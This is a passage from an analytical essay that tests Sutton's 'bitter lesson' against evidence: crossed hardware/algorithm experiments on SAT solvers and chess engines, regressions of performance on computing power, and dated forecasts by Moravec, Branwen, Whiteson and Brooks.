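| Boosted trees | Neural networks and pretrained table models | Partly displaced |
| Physics-based weather forecasts | AIFS | Partly displaced, with hybrids in development |
| ECMWF's physics-based analyses | None in daily use at ECMWF | Unchallenged |

Counting whole systems would miss most of the hand-engineering still in use. Stockfish, for example, could count as a success for engineering or for neural networks, depending on which part the person counting had in mind. Nielsen remarks that hybrids often seem better than either pure approach, and chess and weather forecasting both support this. That conflicts with Sutton's expectation that hybrids will turn out badly in practice.

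The continued use of a hand-engineered system shows only that the people who run it haven't found it worth replacing. The engineered part may be better, or it may be cheaper, easier to check, or a nuisance to remove. The reason affects whether the part is likely to be replaced when computation gets cheaper.

Evidence that an engineered part improves a system comes from removing the part and testing the system without it. Stockfish's developers do this routinely, so its search rules are better tested than most engineered systems. But these tests apply only to one design at a time. A rule that helps Stockfish may be useless in a completely different program that plays just as well.

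If a part survives because it is cheap to run, its advantage should shrink under Sutton's mechanism. Breunig notes that Stockfish can run on a phone, and argues that slightly less accuracy at a fraction of the cost is often the best choice. His other example is out of date. In 2025 he contrasted OpenAI's o3, which reportedly spent about $30,000 per task to score highly on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1, with a tiny specialized model that scored 40.3%. By 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task.

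The price of computation should matter less for parts that survive because people can check or understand them. Nottingham, whose post mostly gives examples in favor of the lesson, mentions that simple feedback rules run thermostats, industrial processes and flight autopilots. The best-known rule adds three corrections, one for the current error, one for accumulated past errors, and one for how fast the error is changing. An engineer can often calculate beforehand whether such a controller will settle or become unstable, which is hard to do for a large neural network, however well it performs in tests. The post covers these rules only in passing and doesn't compare them with learned controllers.

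Some chess players also valued understanding. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, amchess objected to dropping the engine's hand-written evaluation because, though weaker, it matched the ideas in strategy books, so players could adapt it to their own level. The developers, who were trying to win games, removed it anyway.

The same formula is also the clearest case of a part that outlived its usefulness. It stayed in Stockfish, one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, for three years, and by the end it added about two Elo points. Its presence in the code in 2022 was therefore not evidence for the value of expert knowledge. In organisations that test less, engineered parts could easily last for decades after they stop helping.

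Breunig's objection to Sutton's four fields helps explain a further problem with the sample. In all four, success is easy to score and the tasks can be represented as data, and a learning program needs both. The rules of chess also have no loopholes, so a program that wins in a strange way has still won. In a business, people who game their targets may do nothing for the company.

Breunig was replying to Ethan Mollick, who had suggested that any organisation that could define quality and supply enough examples might get good results from AI agents, even without understanding its own processes. Breunig doubts that many organisations could meet those conditions.

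Chess, table prediction and weather forecasting also have clear scores, because the sample includes only fields with public contests on the same test. Learning had most of what it needs in these fields, which makes the survival of their engineered parts more impressive. But the sample leaves out work that nobody can score, such as deciding which complaints a company should take seriously. A learned system has little to train on there, so hand-made procedures may last much longer. They may also be bad, because nobody can show that they work without a score.

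## Experiments that separate computing power from better algorithms

Sutton attributes most progress in AI to cheaper computation, but programs improved over the same decades as machines. Comparing a 1999 program on a 1999 computer with a 2019 program on a 2019 computer shows only the combined effect of both improvements. A crossed experiment separates them by also running the old program on the new computer and the new program on the old one. If the old program on the new computer does better than the reverse pairing, faster machines mattered more than better algorithms, and if it does worse, better algorithms mattered more. Because researchers run all the tests themselves, the result doesn't depend on how anyone remembers the history.

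### SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this experiment on SAT solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They took the idea from a thought experiment about integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers.

A SAT solver takes a list of yes-or-no conditions and looks for a way to satisfy them all. Suppose a manager needs Ann or Bob to work on Monday. If Ann works, Carl must work too, because he drives her, but Ann and Carl can't work the same shift. A solver might start by assuming that Ann works. Carl would then have to both work and not work, so Ann can't work and Bob must. With 300 people there are about 10⁹⁰ possible rotas, too many to try one by one.

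In the early 1990s, the leading solvers guessed a value, followed its consequences and backed up when they hit a contradiction. In the late 1990s, researchers added clause learning, in which the solver works out which guesses caused the contradiction and records a condition that rules out that combination. For example, a solver might settle the shifts of 50 other people and then guess that Ann works, which leads to a contradiction regardless of those 50 shifts. An older solver could repeat the same failed guess for every arrangement of the other 50 people. A solver with clause learning records "Ann doesn't work" and never again guesses that she works.

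Fichte and colleagues tested three old solvers and three new ones on two computers. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a 2019 machine with a Xeon processor. Every solver attempted the same 200 problems on both computers, with 15 minutes for each problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
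| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the three old solvers* | 53 | 80 |
| *Average of the three new solvers* | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers solved it, both teams solved 124. Fichte and colleagues saw no clear winner, only a slight advantage for the new solvers, and concluded that algorithms had been at least as important as hardware.

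The averages also show why there is no single figure for the share due to algorithms, since the new solvers and the new computer each add many more problems when the other is already in place. Going from old solvers on the old computer to new solvers on the new one adds 138 solved problems. If the computer is upgraded first, it adds 27 and the solvers then add 111, so algorithms seem to account for 80% of the progress. If the solvers are upgraded first, they add 41 and the computer then adds 97, so the share for algorithms drops to 30%.

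Some new solvers also seem to depend on new computers. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race for solvers, did best on the 2019 computer but was the weakest of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines.

The choice of problems probably helped the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues took the problems from an established collection, based on competitions in 2009 and 2012, that developers had often used to tune their programs. Other choices worked against the new hardware. For example, the team left out parallel solvers because the old computer could do little in parallel, and this excluded one of the main ways in which computers have become faster.

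A side experiment bears more directly on Sutton's claim. It used solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote his own versions of solvers from different eras in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. His solver without clause learning solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one. His solver with clause learning solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Twenty years of faster hardware therefore gave almost no benefit to the older method in its plain form, although it solved 45 on the new computer when a separate program simplified each problem first. Sutton also says that some methods can use extra computation and others can't, but the gain here also depended on someone inventing clause learning.

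### Chess programs on slower computers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* whether something like MapleSat19's trouble on old hardware might explain much of the progress in chess. He offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. If new chess programs are better mainly because programmers wrote them for bigger computers, they should lose most of their advantage on small ones.

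A test on one modern chess program suggests that such programs keep much of their strength on old hardware. For *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) ran thousands of games between Stockfish 8, a version from before the program had a neural network, and slowed-down copies of itself, with older programs included for calibration. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, ran on a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimated the same program's rating at about 3,000 on a typical 1997 PC.

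Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish could examine and converted this limit into the speed of older processors, rather than running the program on a 1994 computer. The experiment left the amount of memory unchanged, which Hippke admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. An error of 50% in the estimated speed would make little difference, since Stockfish needed at most a hundredth of the computation that the old programs needed for the same strength.

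Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tried a more direct test after hearing two strong players argue that faster computers explained all the real progress in chess programs over the previous ten years. He ran the new Komodo 8 on a smartphone against a leading program from 2006 on a desktop computer 50 times faster. Komodo won five points to one. Six games are too few to measure the gap accurately, but the two players would have expected the desktop to win easily.

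The other test, running an old program on a new computer, turned out to be harder. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that it is better but not by how much. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore covers a shorter period and compares the Stockfish of 2013 with that of 2021. A good desktop processor costing under $1,000 examined 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so the hardware had become about eight times faster. The 2013 program needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the 2021 program.

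From these results, Hippke attributed 30% to 50% of the progress to computing power and the rest to algorithms. The upper figure may be too high. Eight times more computation gained the old program 189 Elo points, and Hippke divided this by the 379-point gap between the two programs on an independent rating list. But that list rates all programs on comparable hardware, so the 379 points already measure software alone. The 189 points from hardware should be added to that, which makes hardware's share of the total about a third. Counting doublings of computation gives a similar share, three of eight, because the faster hardware was worth three doublings and the better software was worth five.

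All of Hippke's games between the two versions were fast ones, lasting 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different split.

The software in these experiments took a lot of computation to produce. By 2021, Stockfish's neural network and search rules had been developed with heavy computing, and running the finished program on an old computer uses the results without repeating that work. Leela Chess Zero, which was trained through self-play, is a more extreme case. Hippke estimated that it would play at a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium PC, better than Kasparov, though Stockfish 8 would need only half as much computation to do the same. Nobody could have trained Leela on such a computer in a reasonable time. The experiments separate the computation a program uses while it runs from everything that went into making it, and for a learned system the second part is often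 much larger.

The same problem arises with language models, where training takes most of the computation in any one model's development. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same amount of computation, so the comparison is like half of a crossed experiment. Epoch AI's very rough estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training from better algorithms is in the same units as Hippke's factor of 32 for chess, but neither figure counts the experiments behind the improvement. A full crossing would also require spending a 2026 training budget on a 2020 recipe, which companies have little commercial reason to do.

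### Performance and computing power over decades

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, took a statistical approach that covers more fields and longer periods. They collected records of computer systems' performance and computing power in five fields, and for each field fitted a straight line relating performance to the number of tenfold increases in computing power.

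| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times more computing power | Variation tied to computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

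The last column shows how closely the data follow the line, from zero if computing power did not help predict a chess program's strength to 100% if every program sat exactly on the line. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of all improvement. They also stress that each equal step in performance takes ten times as much computation as the last.

A high percentage in the last column doesn't mean that computing power caused that share of the progress, because algorithms were improving at the same time. In an invented example, computing power grows tenfold every decade and adds 200 points to a chess program's rating, while better algorithms add another 100. Ratings then rise by 300 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. The data fall exactly on a line, so the method ties 100% of the variation to computing power, although a third of the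 progress came from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their figure covers computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

Thompson and colleagues rely on experiments by people in each field to argue that more computing power causes better performance. The US weather agency NOAA, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to test whether a computer twice as fast would improve its forecasts. They also argue that organisations wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that more computing power improves performance, but they don't show how much of the past improvement it explains.

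In chess, Hippke measured a gain of 189 points from eight times more computation, equivalent to about 210 for ten times more, and Deep Blue's team estimated 200 when planning its hardware. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 is somewhat higher, as expected if it includes some algorithmic progress. In their data, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year while computing power grew by 38% a year. At 200 points for each tenfold increase, the extra computing power explains about 28 of those points, or three-quarters.

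That is far more than the third that Hippke's tests suggest for 2013 to 2021, but the periods are different. Thompson and colleagues used chess data starting in 1957 and found that spending on chess hardware peaked around the Deep Blue matches and then fell. A field that has stopped buying bigger machines will get more of its progress from software. The share due to computation therefore depends on the years studied as well as on the field.

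The oil figures are the least reliable. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, its drilling success rate should have risen by more than 200 points, which is impossible. Thompson and colleagues avoid this result by also estimating that the loss of easy sites lowered the success rate by 14 points a year. But computing power rose almost in step with time, so the data can hardly separate the benefit of more computing power from the effect of harder drilling.

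Selection also affects the fields and data. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but dropped two that had too few data points and a third, Chevron, because they didn't trust its data. They reviewed around 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the computing power for only five systems. Groups that use a lot of computation may be more likely to report it, and the five include DeepMind's two AlphaFold systems, which are famous because they succeeded. Chess, Go and SAT solving have long records because they have clear scores, and that same feature may make Sutton's examples unrepresentative.

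Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, cite a similar result for computer vision, in which computation explains 71% of the differences in performance on ImageNet. They then quote Sutton's essay as an elegant summary of why computing resources matter. But a strong link between computation and performance isn't enough to support his lesson, as weather forecasting shows. It had the closest fit of the five fields, yet its systems were physics models full of built-in knowledge. NOAA's error for forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017 as its computing power grew enormously. A finer grid lets the same equations describe the atmosphere more accurately, and doubling the resolution takes about eight times as much computation. Sutton expects the gains from built-in knowledge to level off and methods that use computation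 to overtake it. In weather forecasting, built-in knowledge was a way of using more computation, and forecasts kept improving for 45 years.

### Which side a better algorithm belongs to

In a presentation on the lesson, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The crossed experiments count against the hard reading, since better algorithms improved SAT solving about as much as 20 years of hardware progress did, and improved chess programs more than eight years of hardware progress did. How the experiments bear on the soft reading depends on what kind of algorithm produced the gains.

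Clause learning is a general method by Sutton's standard. The solver that schedules Ann and Bob can also check a chip design without any new rules about chips, and it solves more problems on a faster computer. Monte Carlo tree search in Go is general in the same way. Go is the clearest success in Sutton's essay, yet it had the smallest share of variation tied to computing power in Thompson and colleagues' data, at 49%. Part of the rest comes from the invention of tree search and better ways to learn, which are what Sutton recommends. The share tied to computing power is therefore not evidence for or against him, whether it is low as in Go or high as in weather forecasting.

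Integer factorization is a better counterexample because its algorithms are built on knowledge of one task. Nielsen gives no figures for his claim that human insight outran Moore's law in factorization, but arithmetic shows how it could. The schoolbook method divides a number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until one of them divides it exactly. A 100-digit number could need about 10⁵⁰ divisions, and a computer 1,000 times faster could handle numbers only six digits longer in the same time.

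Mathematicians found a way around most of this work. To factor 1,649, they can start with 41², which is 32 more than 1,649, and 43², which is 200 more. The product of 32 and 200 is 6,400, or 80², although neither number is itself a square. The product of 41 and 43 is 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649. By the rules of remainders, 114² − 80² must then be a multiple of 1,649. It equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194, and removing the factors of two leaves 17 × 97, which is 1,649.

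Modern methods collect huge numbers of such near misses and combine them. By the standard formula, the fastest known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, needs very roughly 10¹⁶ steps for a 100-digit number. That is a saving of a factor of about 10³⁴ over schoolbook division, while 50 years of computers doubling in speed every two years gives a factor of only about 3 × 10⁷. The comparison overstates the gain from algorithms since computers arrived, because mathematicians already knew better methods than schoolbook division before then, but the gain would still be larger than the gain from hardware if measured from a much better starting method.

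That number theory is useless in chess or speech recognition, so it counts as built-in knowledge. A defender of Sutton can argue that factoring is a hybrid, because the sieve also searches through an enormous number of candidates and handles larger numbers on faster computers. Even so, the human part contributed far more than the hardware, which was possible because arithmetic has exact rules. Someone who understands remainders can prove that the shortcut always works, which nobody can do for a rule about good chess positions.

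### Scoring 20 years of computer vision papers

A crossed experiment treats an algorithm as a finished product and has no measure of how general it is. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure this for research papers. They took a random sample of about 200 papers from each year's CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. They gave the title and abstract of each to three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Each model scored the paper from 0 to 10 on five questions drawn from Sutton's essay:

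- whether it relies on learning more than on human engineering
- whether it relies on search more than on hand-made rules of thumb
- whether it would improve with more computation
- whether its method is general
- whether it rests on basic mathematical principles more than on imitating the brain

The scores for learning and for improving with more computation rose over the 20 years, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, when deep learning was taking over the field. The search score showed no such rise, although search is one of the two techniques that Sutton recommends.

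Yousefi and Collins then checked whether papers with higher total scores received more citations. The total score explained less than 7% of the variation in citations in most years, and at most 17%, in 2015. In 2024, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 14% more citations. Yousefi and Collins suggest that following the lesson may increase a paper's influence.

When the calculation includes all five scores, papers that scored higher on search received fewer citations in every year from 2016 to 2021. In 2024, papers that scored higher on learning also received fewer citations. Yousefi and Collins warn that the five scores tend to be correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to trust. They counted citations on 20 July 2024, only weeks after that year's conference, so the 2024 figures mostly reflect early attention.

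Hindsight may have biased the scoring. The instructions gave deep learning as an example of a general method and hand-designed features as a counterexample, so a high score partly means that the paper used deep learning. The language models were also trained on text written after deep learning won, so their scores for a 2006 abstract might partly reflect how its approach later fared. Yousefi and Collins had no human experts check the scores. The three models agreed fairly well on four of the five questions and hardly at all on the one about basic principles, but they could share a bias even where they agreed.

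Citations are a poor measure of whether a method is right. Researchers cite the data they used, the method they adapted and the rival method they beat, and they cite more of whatever is in fashion. If many people in a field believe the bitter lesson, papers that follow it will attract citations whether or not it is true. Far more researchers also worked on deep learning after 2012, and they tended to cite earlier deep learning papers.

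The study has an advantage over Sutton's essay because its papers are a random sample and include many that led nowhere. For 2010 and 2011, the total score explained none of the variation in citations, even though those papers had 13 or 14 years to benefit from the rise of deep learning. So a 2010 paper that matched Sutton's advice more closely was no more likely to become influential, at least by this rough measure. A researcher who followed his advice in general terms that year might have had no better chance of picking the right method.

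## Predictions made before the outcome was known

Unlike Sutton's essay, a dated prediction is published before the results are known. Later events can't change which facts the forecaster relied on, and the printed text can correct the forecaster's memory if it errs, as the memories of Fischhoff's subjects did about what they had said about Nixon's trips.

A prediction is most informative when the other side expects it to fail. Suppose a believer in the bitter lesson gives a general method a 90% chance of leading some field within five years, and a sceptic gives it 30%. The odds in favour of the believer's view triple if the method leads and fall to a seventh of what they were if it doesn't. A forecast that computers will get faster doesn't change the odds, because both sides expect it.

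Dating a forecast doesn't remove selection, since people tend to quote the forecasts that came true. A fair test has to include the misses.

### Moravec's arithmetic

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument 43 years before Sutton. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) claimed that computers were about a million times too weak for human-level intelligence, and that the shortage of computing power was pushing researchers to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist. Moravec compared them to people trying to design an ideal aeroplane from first principles, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly".

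Moravec based the figure of a million partly on human vision. The eye takes in about ten images a second, each of roughly a million points, and he assumed that the brain performs about 1,000 simple operations on each image, such as finding edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10, the computer in his laboratory, needed 160 seconds for each operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reckoned that $1,000 would buy a machine nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, and that prices would fall a thousandfold over the next ten years, so that by about 1986 a machine equivalent to a human would cost a million dollars.

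Moravec was wrong by decades, and his own later figures show why. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he described computer capacity as doubling every 18 months to two years over that period, a 30- to 100-fold improvement per decade. He also raised his estimate of the brain's power from around a million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to 100 million. On those figures, a million dollars in 1986 would have bought less than a thousandth of the brain's computing power.

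The AI pioneer John McCarthy may have written *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which comes from his computer files. It suggests that the AI ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times more processing power. It also objects that if computers lacked only speed, a slow computer should be able to do the same work slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, so Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate his brute-force solution to vision.

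He couldn't, because nobody had the program. But the later history of vision suggests that researchers needed the extra computation to find a good vision program as well as to run it. AlexNet learned its program from about a million photographs, and at two days per photograph a PDP-10 would have needed some 5,000 years to go through them once. McCarthy also believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. Nobody has done it, but he gave no date, so strictly the claim is still open.

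Moravec's 1998 forecast has been much more accurate. A human retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each one, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He predicted that home computers would have this much power before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. By the company's figures, it can do about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or 105 million MIPS if each operation counts as an instruction.

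That conversion is generous, because a graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that splits into thousands of identical pieces. Moravec also expected memory to grow as fast as speed. He estimated that a brain holds about 100 million megabytes, and a well-equipped home computer has about a thousandth of that.

Nobody knows whether the brain's work requires 100 million MIPS. Moravec thought chess supported his figure. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But by Hippke's estimate, Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop from 1994, a machine of very roughly 100 MIPS. If so, Deep Blue's speed is weak evidence of how much computation good chess requires.

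The more interesting forecast in Moravec's 1998 paper is that learning would become more important as computers grew more powerful. He noticed that the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were carefully written by hand, while programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable parameters that learning could set them better than programmers could. Software for reading printed text had also moved, within about a decade, from hand-made detectors for parts of letters to learning everything from examples. The forecast is close to Sutton's lesson, and Moravec published it 14 years before AlexNet. Hand-designed features went on to dominate computer vision for most of that time (SIFT dates from 1999), so a sceptic could reasonably have doubted the forecast. It is probably the strongest dated prediction in the lesson's favour.

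His forecasts about robots are less impressive. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make possible machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. By 1998 he was comparing a 100-MIPS self-driving vehicle to a housefly. That year he also pictured growing computer power as a flood that had already covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction by about the middle of this century. Machines that can hold a conversation have arrived well ahead of machines that can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, so computers are not acquiring the last three abilities at the same time.

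### Sutton's essay as a forecast

Sutton's essay contains no dated forecast, but it implies that the next big advances would come from search and learning with more computation. Language is a fair test of this because it was not one of his four cases. OpenAI's GPT-3 came out in May 2020, 14 months after the essay. It was about 117 times larger than GPT-2, an earlier network that was also trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 could translate, unscramble words and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples, without further training on those tasks. Language models are the lesson's biggest success since the essay if they count as an instance of it, which some people dispute because the models learn from human writing.

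A 2026 article on the economics website Econlib about what proved prescient in Sutton's essay cites AlphaZero, language models, and the replacement of hand-made image features by convolutional networks. AlphaZero and the change in computer vision came before the essay, so only language models can count as a forecast that came true. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post, says language models have already "proved" the lesson, but success in one field can't prove a claim about every field.

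Sutton's explanation has held up less well than his conclusion. He attributed the lesson to the falling price of computation. GPT-4 came out less than three years after GPT-3 and, by outside estimates, took around 60 times as much computation to train. A price that halves every two years would explain less than a threefold increase. Most of the rest came from spending more money. The Econlib article suggests that people who underestimated AI progress may have failed to foresee how much investors would spend on it, and Sutton's essay gave them no reason to expect that spending.

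### Language models after GPT-3

The essayist Gwern Branwen made more specific forecasts in *The scaling hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that if a suitable kind of network gets enough data and computation, ever more sophisticated abilities will emerge without anyone designing them. The essay bears the same date as the GPT-3 paper, 28 May 2020, so GPT-3 doesn't count as a successful forecast. Branwen admits that GPT-3 surprised him, because he had suspected that the gains from scale were beginning to shrink. He has also edited the page, adding notes as late as 2025, so not everything on it was written in 2020.

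His most precise forecast uses a formula from GPT-3's developers for a model's error in predicting text:

error = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

*C* is the computation used in training, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives an error of 1.73. A model trained with 1,000 times as much computation would have an error of 1.24, which is 28% lower. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's error on this measure, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

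Branwen compared this fall with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he thought had halved the error, but he seems to have mixed two units. He calculated GPT-2's error, 3.3, with base-2 logarithms, while the formula uses natural logarithms. In the formula's units GPT-2's error is 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because it means a fall about as large as the one he forecast was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities.

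In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that he didn't know what new abilities larger models would learn, and knew of nobody who did. But he did expect models to beat many tests by the time they had ten trillion weights, such as WinoGrande, in which a model must work out which of two things a sentence refers to. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023, against about 94% for people. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but Chinchilla had already shown that the number of weights was a poor measure of scale anyway.

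Branwen's worst predictions were about how people would behave. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research plans, much less start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for GPT-3's second anniversary, he predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and he has since called this his most important wrong prediction.

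He was more successful on technical matters, but he grades his own predictions leniently. He predicted that neural networks would finish taking over prediction from tabular data, and rates this "largely true", although *TabArena* found boosted trees still strong contenders in 2025. He also thought that very simple networks without attention, the transformer's way of relating each piece of its input to every other piece, might match transformers at scale. A believer in the lesson should expect this result, since it removes some of the structure that designers build in. He concedes that the simpler networks have remained "distinctly inferior".

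Less famous forecasters also had mixed results. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* scores guesses that its author made eight days after Sutton's essay. The author correctly expected GPT-3 in 2020 and guessed that it would train on 400 gigabytes of text, fairly close to the actual 570. But the author also expected OpenAI to train it on pictures and to keep it secret until 2021. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* records a forecast that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when the record was 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the forecaster was right to expect a record but predicted less than half of the improvement.

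That forecast started from the model's expected error on text, which scaling laws predict more reliably than they predict test scores. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, from Epoch AI, hid the results of the models with the most computation, fitted curves to the rest, and checked how well the curves predicted the hidden scores. Overall scores on two large collections of tasks, one of them MMLU, were fairly predictable. The check is useful, but Epoch AI's researchers already knew how language models had turned out when they chose which kinds of curve to try. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which extended similar trends forward from GPT-3, warned that such forecasts become much less reliable the further they go.

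### Whiteson's list of essential parts

In his 2019 reply to Sutton, Shimon Whiteson named four pieces of human knowledge that he thought deep learning needed, and all four have turned out to be replaceable.

| Component | What it does | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Applies the same small detector all over an image | Attention between patches of the image, from 2020 |
| LSTM (long short-term memory) | Reads a sequence one item at a time and learns what to remember | Transformers, from 2017 |
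| ReLU | Passes on positive signals and turns negative ones into zero | Smoother curves, such as the GELU in GPT-3 (2020) |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales signals using their average and spread over a batch of examples | Layer normalisation, which needs only one example, in transformers |

LSTMs were already losing ground when Whiteson wrote. An LSTM processes words one at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once. *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) credits this parallelism with greatly improving training efficiency. Branwen suspects that networks like LSTMs would also have produced something like GPT-3, at a higher cost. If he's right, transformers won largely because they suited the available chips, as in Hooker's hardware lottery, and not because they contained less human knowledge.

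Convolution stopped being essential to image recognition about a year and a half after Sutton's essay. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so that an image 224 pixels wide and high becomes 196 patches, and lets every patch draw information from every other. It has no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches matter most. The first one, from 2020, set a new standard after training on more than 300 million images, according to Nottingham, who takes this as proof that "inductive priors" (assumptions that designers build into a learning system) "can be bought with scale". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also reports that vision transformers beat convolutional networks by a significant margin when the models and datasets were larger.

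Convolutional networks matched vision transformers once researchers gave them similar resources, so the transformers' success is a weaker example of the lesson than it first seemed. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced a purely convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers, using design choices that others had mostly tried separately over the previous decade. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 hours of computing on Google's AI chips. The error fell along a predictable curve as the computation grew. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers that used similar amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy.

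Smith and colleagues compared their networks with published scores instead of training both kinds side by side, so the two may not be exactly equal. Even so, the result counts against Sutton as well as Whiteson. Convolution wasn't essential, but it also didn't hold networks back at large scale, though Sutton's account of built-in knowledge suggests it would. Computation mattered more than the choice between the two designs. Their networks also used no batch normalisation, because the designers had found a way to train them without it.

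Whiteson's broader point has held up better than his examples. People designed attention, GELUs and layer normalisation too, so each item on his list was replaced by another human idea. Branwen recalls that researchers tried using large amounts of computation to search automatically for better network designs, which sounds like something Sutton would recommend. Branwen thinks this turned out to be a waste compared with scaling up a standard design that people had already invented.

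### Brooks's objections

Brooks wrote that without convolution, a network would have to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and the computation needed for training would rise "by many orders of magnitude". Vision transformers have to learn most of this, but Smith and colleagues found that they performed about as well as convolutional networks with similar amounts of computation. Brooks was wrong about training on billions of images, though he may be right about small collections, where a vision transformer has less to learn from.

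Brooks cited a doubling time of 20 years for chips, which doesn't fit the chips that AI uses. By Nvidia's specifications, its leading data-centre chip could do 125 trillion low-precision operations a second in 2017 and about 990 trillion in 2022, which is a doubling every 20 months. The 20-year figure probably described ordinary processors running a single program, which have improved much more slowly. Brooks was right that power consumption would rise, since the maximum for these chips went from 300 watts to 700, but operations per watt more than tripled.

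Brooks also expected engineers to need new hardware for every new machine learning problem, because specialised chips would lock in a particular network structure. So far, companies have used the same Nvidia chips for models of language, images and proteins, although Hooker's example of capsule networks shows that designs poorly suited to the chips can be held back. He predicted that the cost of learning from massive data would put such work beyond individuals and even large university departments, which has come true for the largest models. He thought this was not a sustainable way to make progress, but companies and investors have paid for it so far. Private investment in AI in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year, according to the Econlib article.

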